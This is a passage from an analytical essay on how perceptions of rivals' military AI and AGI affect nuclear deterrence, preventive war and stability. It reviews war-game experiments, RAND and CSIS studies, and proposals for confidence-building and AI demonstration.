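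However, the cadets needed advice less. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from their training.

Identifying aircraft in a survey is more like a junior officer's work than a president's. Horowitz and Kahn note that people tend to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which would reduce automation bias in a nuclear crisis. But participants in their survey relied on advice more when the task was harder and they had less time. A nuclear alert would combine very high stakes with very little time, and we cannot tell from these experiments which would matter more.

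### Expectations of military AI

Johnson thought that the public, policymakers and defence communities had badly misjudged what military AI could do, especially in the nuclear field. He mainly blamed popular culture, above all Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thought the greatest risk was that states would use AI in nuclear weapons decisions while it was still unsafe and unreliable. A year later, in *In the AI age, the world must work together* (2021), he described the gap between what people expected of AI and what it could do as "significant (and growing)".

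Johnson did not measure the gap, and AI has improved greatly since he wrote. Officials may now underestimate AI on some tasks. But his concern about premature use does not depend on films being to blame, because a system can be excellent at most tasks and still be unready for one that nobody can properly test it on.

Militaries already use AI advice in conventional war. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States reportedly relied heavily on its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran, which gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In another article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson warned that tools like these could influence nuclear decisions without commanders realising it. A leader who never consults an AI about whether to use nuclear weapons could still depend on reports that one helped produce.

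### Confidence in one's second strike

Horowitz expects that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI, because they have less reason to accept unreliable systems in exchange for greater speed or endurance. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made an earlier form of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), mainly about older automation that followed fixed rules. They expected autonomous systems to appeal most to countries that feared they could not retaliate without such systems.

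The Soviet Union provides some evidence that fear of a first strike makes automation more attractive. Late in the Cold War, its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, they reportedly considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles automatically. They seem to have chosen instead a version called Perimeter, which would pass the authority to launch to commanders in the field and so keep people in the decision.

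Horowitz contrasts Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones with American caution. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, especially for nuclear missions. But the two countries differ in other ways. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they do not trust their soldiers, which could also explain Russia's interest.

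Confidence can vary within a country too. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated, AI-based response system to preserve its deterrent. They were not setting American policy, but their reasoning fits Horowitz's claim, since they proposed automation because they worried about the deterrent. China fits the claim less clearly. Johnson counts it among the states less confident in their second strike, yet it has joined the United States, Britain and France in saying that it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. States can easily make such statements, which are hard to check, and Horowitz calls his claim an "empirical question".

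If he is right, a government that overrates a rival's tracking software may lose confidence in its own second strike, then rely too much on immature AI to warn it of an attack. Johnson writes that China feared its early-warning systems could not cope with a disarming American strike, so it gave priority to making sure they would not miss one. Making a warning system less likely to miss an attack usually makes it more likely to give false alarms.

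Better training might bring a military's trust in its own AI closer to what the system's performance justifies, but it would not correct a rival's beliefs about the system. The rival has never used it and has little reason to accept the owner's account of it.

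## Uncertainty about a rival's AI

A government that cannot test a rival's AI may be unsure what the AI can do even after weighing the evidence correctly. This uncertainty differs from a false belief, which better information can correct.

Uncertainty can still frighten a government, even when its average estimate stays the same. In the earlier example of a country with 20 launchers, a government sure that each had a 30 per cent chance of surviving a first strike would see a 0.08 per cent chance of losing them all. If it instead thought the survival rate was equally likely to be 55 per cent or 5 per cent, the average would still be 30 per cent, but the chance of losing every launcher would rise to about 18 per cent, almost all of it from the 5 per cent case. Confirming the average would not reassure this government, because it needs a reason to rule out the 5 per cent rate.

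The same doubts might still hold an attacker back, since it would see an 82 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives.

### The CSIS experiment

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two war games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security.

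The players advised an invented country, Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, apart from the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew what Purple's AI could do, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple's leaders used it. The players did not know that Purple was following a script that escalated every round whatever they did.

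In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, ranked from 1 (mildest) to 6. The group that knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from the group that did not in the kinds of pressure chosen or in its overall strength. But the group that knew about the AI chose 10 responses at level 1 and 14 (36 per cent) at level 3, while the other group chose 4 at level 1 and 23 (60 per cent) at level 3. Players who knew about the AI expected it to detect weak signals, while the others used stronger signals to test what Purple could do.

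The players who were uncertain about Purple's AI also wanted more diplomatic contact and reconnaissance. Some worried that Purple would respond to the extra reconnaissance by deploying forces, but the group thought the information was worth the risk.

Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. Players had to choose a military response and decide which part of Purple's military network to attack. Again the groups' choices did not differ significantly, but their reasoning did. Players who knew about the AI discussed confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down, while the others preferred to hit Purple's weapons. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice.

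In the third round, Purple attacked Green itself with conventional weapons, hitting early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The group that knew about the AI mostly chose limited strikes. The other group chose significantly stronger but still non-nuclear strikes, and argued that escalating now would prevent something worse. Yet the groups did not differ significantly, in this round or the one before, in how likely they thought it was that their responses would lead to nuclear escalation.

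The third-round result supports the idea that uncertainty about AI can make people act more forcefully, but it was the only significant difference in at least six comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The first-round difference at level 3 is even weaker evidence, because level 3 is one of six levels and each player gave up to three responses.

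The lack of other significant differences does not show that uncertainty had no effect. With 14 or 15 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average ratings only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average member of one group above roughly 86 per cent of the other. CSIS concluded that AI poses no risks "on its own", which a study of 29 people could not establish, though it also called for more players, more non-Americans and more levels of AI capability.

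The script also limits the result. Purple escalated regardless of how players responded, so the game could not show whether a stronger response would have made Purple back down or provoked it. CSIS describes the known AI as balanced with Green's, so the experiment compared a rival whose AI was unknown with one whose AI was equal. Players might have been most aggressive if they had known that Purple's AI was far ahead.

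The main problem with using the CSIS game to test Geist and Lohn's argument is that both countries had a second-strike capability. Players had no reason to think that Purple's AI could take Green's away, even when Purple bombed some of the bases and radars that supported it. CSIS also didn't give anyone a false estimate. In a closer test, every group would have the same arsenal but receive a different estimate of how many launchers would survive an attack, with some estimates wrong and others uncertain. Researchers would then ask players whether they wanted to disperse their forces, launch on warning or strike first.

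### Beliefs about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. It broadens the problem of perception, because a government may fear a range of weapons that nobody has invented yet rather than one piece of tracking software.

In his 2025 RAND testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre warned that the threshold for action would depend on "perceived capabilities" and rivals' intentions as well as on what AI could actually do. One of his examples was a cyber weapon so effective that it could stop an enemy from retaliating in kind. A government that expected a rival to get such a weapon first might build up its arms or attack. But Mitre also noted that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered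 more than inventing it first. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

Some evidence suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give such an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been more likely to hold them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about an AI race in which players acting as governments sometimes use force to stop the leader when they think they are falling behind. Like the RAND exercises, the game provides evidence about how players behave rather than how governments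 do.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on whether uncertainty or speed is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, considers uncertainty the greater danger. She thinks states are most likely to misjudge each other in the long period before AGI arrives, so developing it faster could make the world safer if rivals could follow one another's progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety and leaves them too little time to understand what is happening.

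Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's argument also depends on how much racing raises the danger each year. Shortening the uncertain period from 15 years to five would reduce the total risk only if the yearly risk rose less than about threefold. And she assumes that governments could observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. Without that transparency, racing would give them less time to find out what a rival had built.

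### Preemption and preventive war

A state preempts when it attacks because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. It fights a preventive war when it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. Brundage describes a "preemptive war" to stop a rival from developing dangerous AI, but by these definitions most such wars would be preventive. The distinction matters partly because preemption may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

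The kind of AI a state fears also affects what could reassure it. A government that fears tracking software may want proof that no attack is coming this week, while one that fears AGI may want proof that its rival will not dominate it in five years. The rival cannot give that second proof even if its intentions are peaceful, because its leaders may change and may not know what their AI will be able to do.

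In a simplified calculation, a preventive attack looks worthwhile if

q × p × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, q is the chance that attacking would prevent this, L is the loss the attacker would suffer from the rival's advantage, and C is the cost of attacking. If a government puts p at 20 per cent and q at 50 per cent, L must be more than ten times C. If it becomes certain that the rival will gain the advantage, L need only be more than twice C. As with deterrence, these are all beliefs, and a government could change its decision without any change in the rival's AI.

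*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study quoted by the newsletter Import AI, likewise finds that the danger of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect the first state's lead to last.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the 2025 collection, points out that fear leads to war only if deterrence also fails. A major war between nuclear powers could bring nuclear retaliation, so he expects it to remain relatively easy to deter. He is more worried about sabotage, cyberattacks or assassinations, which an attacker might hope to conceal. These would be less risky for the attacker than a major war, but could escalate if the victim discovered who was responsible.

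China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests it could let American companies develop AGI first, copy what they learned and try to use it better. In that case, sabotaging American progress would also hurt China.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to help prevent instability. Under their plan, "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that governments would have no clear threshold for when to strike and that their intelligence about rivals would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Both sides would grow more suspicious of each other's AI, and a misunderstanding could lead to an attack.

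Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven, and thinks leaders will see this clearly enough to remain calm. He saw little sign that American or Chinese officials expected a sudden, decisive defeat. But if Jervis was right about how beliefs persist, a government that already expects a rival to dominate it can interpret each small improvement in the rival's AI as confirmation.

### Could a large AI lead endanger retaliation?

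Fear of a rival's AI might also be justified if, as Pimpale argues, AI makes a disarming strike affordable. The attacker would have to stop the defender from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Radar satellites might detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites could use lasers to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would see it only from time to time. On the taboo against using nuclear weapons, Pimpale argues that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That figure is for a successful strike and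 excludes deaths from any retaliation.

His cost estimates are less convincing. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by doing most of the intellectual work, and he uses the accounts of two American rocket companies to show how much that work costs. Research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. But even if AI eliminated all of these costs, 31 to 51 per cent of the companies' spending would remain. To cut the total tenfold, AI would also have to make production about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

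Pimpale partly answers this, because the price of components also includes intellectual work. A device that helps a satellite determine its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. The saving would be smaller for parts that are expensive because of their materials or manufacturing labour.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the 2025 collection, doubts, as Horowitz does, that such a complicated strike could succeed, even with very advanced AI. Since nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, leaders would have little reason to trust an AI's estimate of their chances. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's cities.

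These responses might preserve deterrence but reduce stability. A government that discovered a hidden bomb in one of its cities would probably not see it as a harmless attempt to restore the balance. Fearon acknowledges that new weapons and changes in how states control them could be dangerous even if states could still retaliate.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. According to the paper, China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI improves over months or years, but might not if a breakthrough causes a sudden jump. China could use any extra time to build decoys, but also to consider a preventive attack.

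Pimpale's argument makes this choice harder. He thinks a country that is falling behind could try to disrupt its rival's chip supply or sabotage its AI, but only before the rival's lead becomes too large. If he is right, the country would have to act when it had the least evidence that the danger was real.

### Reducing the danger without full information

Governments may be able to make themselves safer without knowing exactly what a rival's AI can do, because a country that can survive an unpleasant surprise has less reason to attack to prevent one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The proposal is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

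The strategy does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down. A country can also protect its own data centres and weapons without the rival's cooperation, which is a practical advantage over disclosure. But Mueller points out in an earlier chapter that protection costs money before anyone knows whether it is necessary, and companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Protecting AI facilities also makes them less useful as hostages, because a country cannot fully protect its AI while leaving it open to attack to reassure a rival.

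Mueller also advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. The American government would find this difficult because companies seeking investment have reason to make big promises about AI, and they speak about it more loudly than officials do.

Confidence-building measures could give rivals more information about each other's AI. Brundage suggests joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Governments could also track the advanced chips that AI developers need, because only a few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But tracking chips does not show what people use them for, and a better algorithm can get more capability from the same hardware. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that RAND now recommends developing tools to follow AI progress abroad and verify possible agreements.

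CSIS calls for a move "from open skies to open algorithms", an allusion to agreements that let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. It wants governments to discuss how they use AI in a crisis and to agree on limits to attacks on the systems that process information and advise leaders, which is a more modest proposal than sharing code. This might prevent some of the mistakes that worried its players, such as leaving an enemy's AI to work from outdated information.

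Inspecting the software itself would be much harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspections would expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. A government could then tell that its rival has military AI, but not whether that AI can find the government's launchers.

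### Should a state show what its AI can do?

A state could try to correct a rival's beliefs by demonstrating its AI. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 CSIS report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses a mathematical model of bargaining to identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense. A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of threatening force more directly. A state facing an equal but reckless rival can reveal one to make the rival reconsider. And a state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal one to try to restore its reputation.

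A state that reveals a weapon too early lets its rival copy it or find a countermeasure, but one that waits too long may lose the chance to influence a crisis. Jensen and his co-authors also cite Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, who argue that revealing a weapon makes more sense when it is hard to counter. Tracking software may be easy to counter, since a rival that learned how it worked could design decoys to fool it.

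All three situations involve a state that wants to look stronger. A state whose AI a rival overrates would have to show that its AI is weaker than the rival believes, which is harder to prove. One successful test can show that software finds launchers, but a failed test might mean only that the owner has hidden its best version. The owner may also prefer to keep the rival uncertain. In 1987 RAND researchers described a strategy of revealing selected American capabilities to exploit Soviet fears of US technology. The strategy gained bargaining power by making Soviet leaders less certain.

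If the aim is stability, however, helping the rival find a countermeasure may be a benefit, as the Soviet response to Star Wars suggests. The owner of tracking software would give up a military advantage, and it might lose something it needed even if it planned to use the software only for defence. But a state that wants its rival to feel secure has to accept that the rival's weapons will be harder to destroy.
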